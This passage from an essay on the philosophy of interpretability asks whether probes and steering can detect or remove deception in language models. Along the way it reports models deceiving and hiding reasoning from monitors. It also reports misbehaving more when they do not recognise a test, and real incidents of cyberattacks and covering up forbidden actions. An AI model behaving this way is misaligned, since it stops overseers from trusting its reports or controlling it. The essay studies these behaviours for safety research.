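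A realist has reason to expect a monitor to generalise if it reads a variable that the model uses whenever it deceives. To show that the model has such a variable, the realist needs examples of several kinds of deception and evidence that changing the variable affects all of them. An instrumentalist expects a monitor to work only as far as new inputs resemble the ones researchers tested, and so would keep testing it on inputs from actual use. A structural realist would check whether different kinds of deception change activations within the same small subspace. If they do, a monitor that reads the whole subspace could work even if no single direction represents deception.

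### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) raises a similar problem about beliefs. Researchers often look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, then treat the position of a model's activations along it as what the model believes. But a direction for "widely believed by experts" might sort most test statements the same way.

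A model might also accept a statement without believing it, as a lawyer can treat a client as innocent during a trial while privately doubting it. Philosophers distinguish the two partly by what changes them. Beliefs respond to evidence, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. Suppose a model uses the same weather forecast to plan a picnic and then a rescue flight. If a probe shows that the model treats "it will stay dry" as true for the picnic but not for the flight, the model probably only accepted the statement. A probe that researchers have tested only on plain statements about geography can't reveal this difference.

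Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start from behaviour across many situations and combine it with evidence from inside the model. Some philosophers see more promise in internal evidence. Friedman and Duede quote Goldstein and Levinstein, who point out that behavioural evidence is more limited for language models than for people, but that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs".

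The weather example suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Researchers need to vary the stakes, but they can read the model's activations as well as its answers when they do. A modest realist can accept this. The argument counts mainly against an auditor who infers a belief or a goal from a probe's score alone.

Smith and colleagues reach a similar position from Dennett's view of beliefs as patterns that help predict behaviour. If we know what an animal wants, which is usually food, safety or a mate, we can often work out what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we may know neither what it wants nor what it believes, so several combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same answer.

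### Changing how a model tends to behave

A disposition is what a model would tend to do in a range of situations, including ones that never arise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when Anthropic's researchers subtracted the direction for recognising tests. Nanda names this result in his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as one of the case studies that influenced his view of the field. An auditor might conclude that Sonnet 4.5 is disposed to misbehave but does so less often when it recognises a test. That is plausible, but the subtraction may also have had other effects. Subtracting other directions of the same length would help show whether those effects matter.

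Suppose a developer instead removes a direction for deception, and the model deceives nobody in 300 test conversations. An instrumentalist can conclude that the rate of deception is probably below 1% in conversations like these, because if the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no cases would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). That may justify using the model for a narrow task. But it doesn't show how the model would behave in a very different setting, and steering often has effects that are hard to predict.

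If there is independent evidence that the model uses this direction whenever it decides to deceive, a realist may go further and predict that removing it will prevent deception in new settings too. The realist can then test that prediction. A structural realist would remove the whole subspace and train a new probe on what is left. If the new probe still detects deception, the model may still have what it needs to deceive. Assuming that only one direction matters is risky, because more than 800 perpendicular vectors made a small model write code.

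If the customer-service model's disposition to keep customers is tacit, there may be no single feature to remove. Removing the latent for questions about cancelling might make its answers to those questions clearer, but the model would still recommend yearly contracts. An auditor who tested only questions about cancelling would wrongly conclude that the disposition was gone. A realist would therefore need to test for other behaviours that the same disposition could produce.

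### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier.

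Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, and some have been involved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on outside systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proven difficult, while translating activations into text is working better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

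This is a retreat from the research programme that ambitious realism inspired, especially from the hope of a complete list of features. The team now judges tools by their results, as an instrumentalist would. It also plans to describe models at several levels of abstraction, which fits Dennett's view that one system can contain more than one real pattern.

The team may still be realist to some extent. Lindsey writes that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator who asks why a model covered up a forbidden action wants the actual cause, which existed before the investigation began. Two explanations might predict the model's future behaviour equally well but give different causes for the cover-up, and an instrumentalist would have no reason to prefer either. Modest realism fits this part of the work better because it lets investigators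 say that the model used a particular representation without claiming to know all the others.
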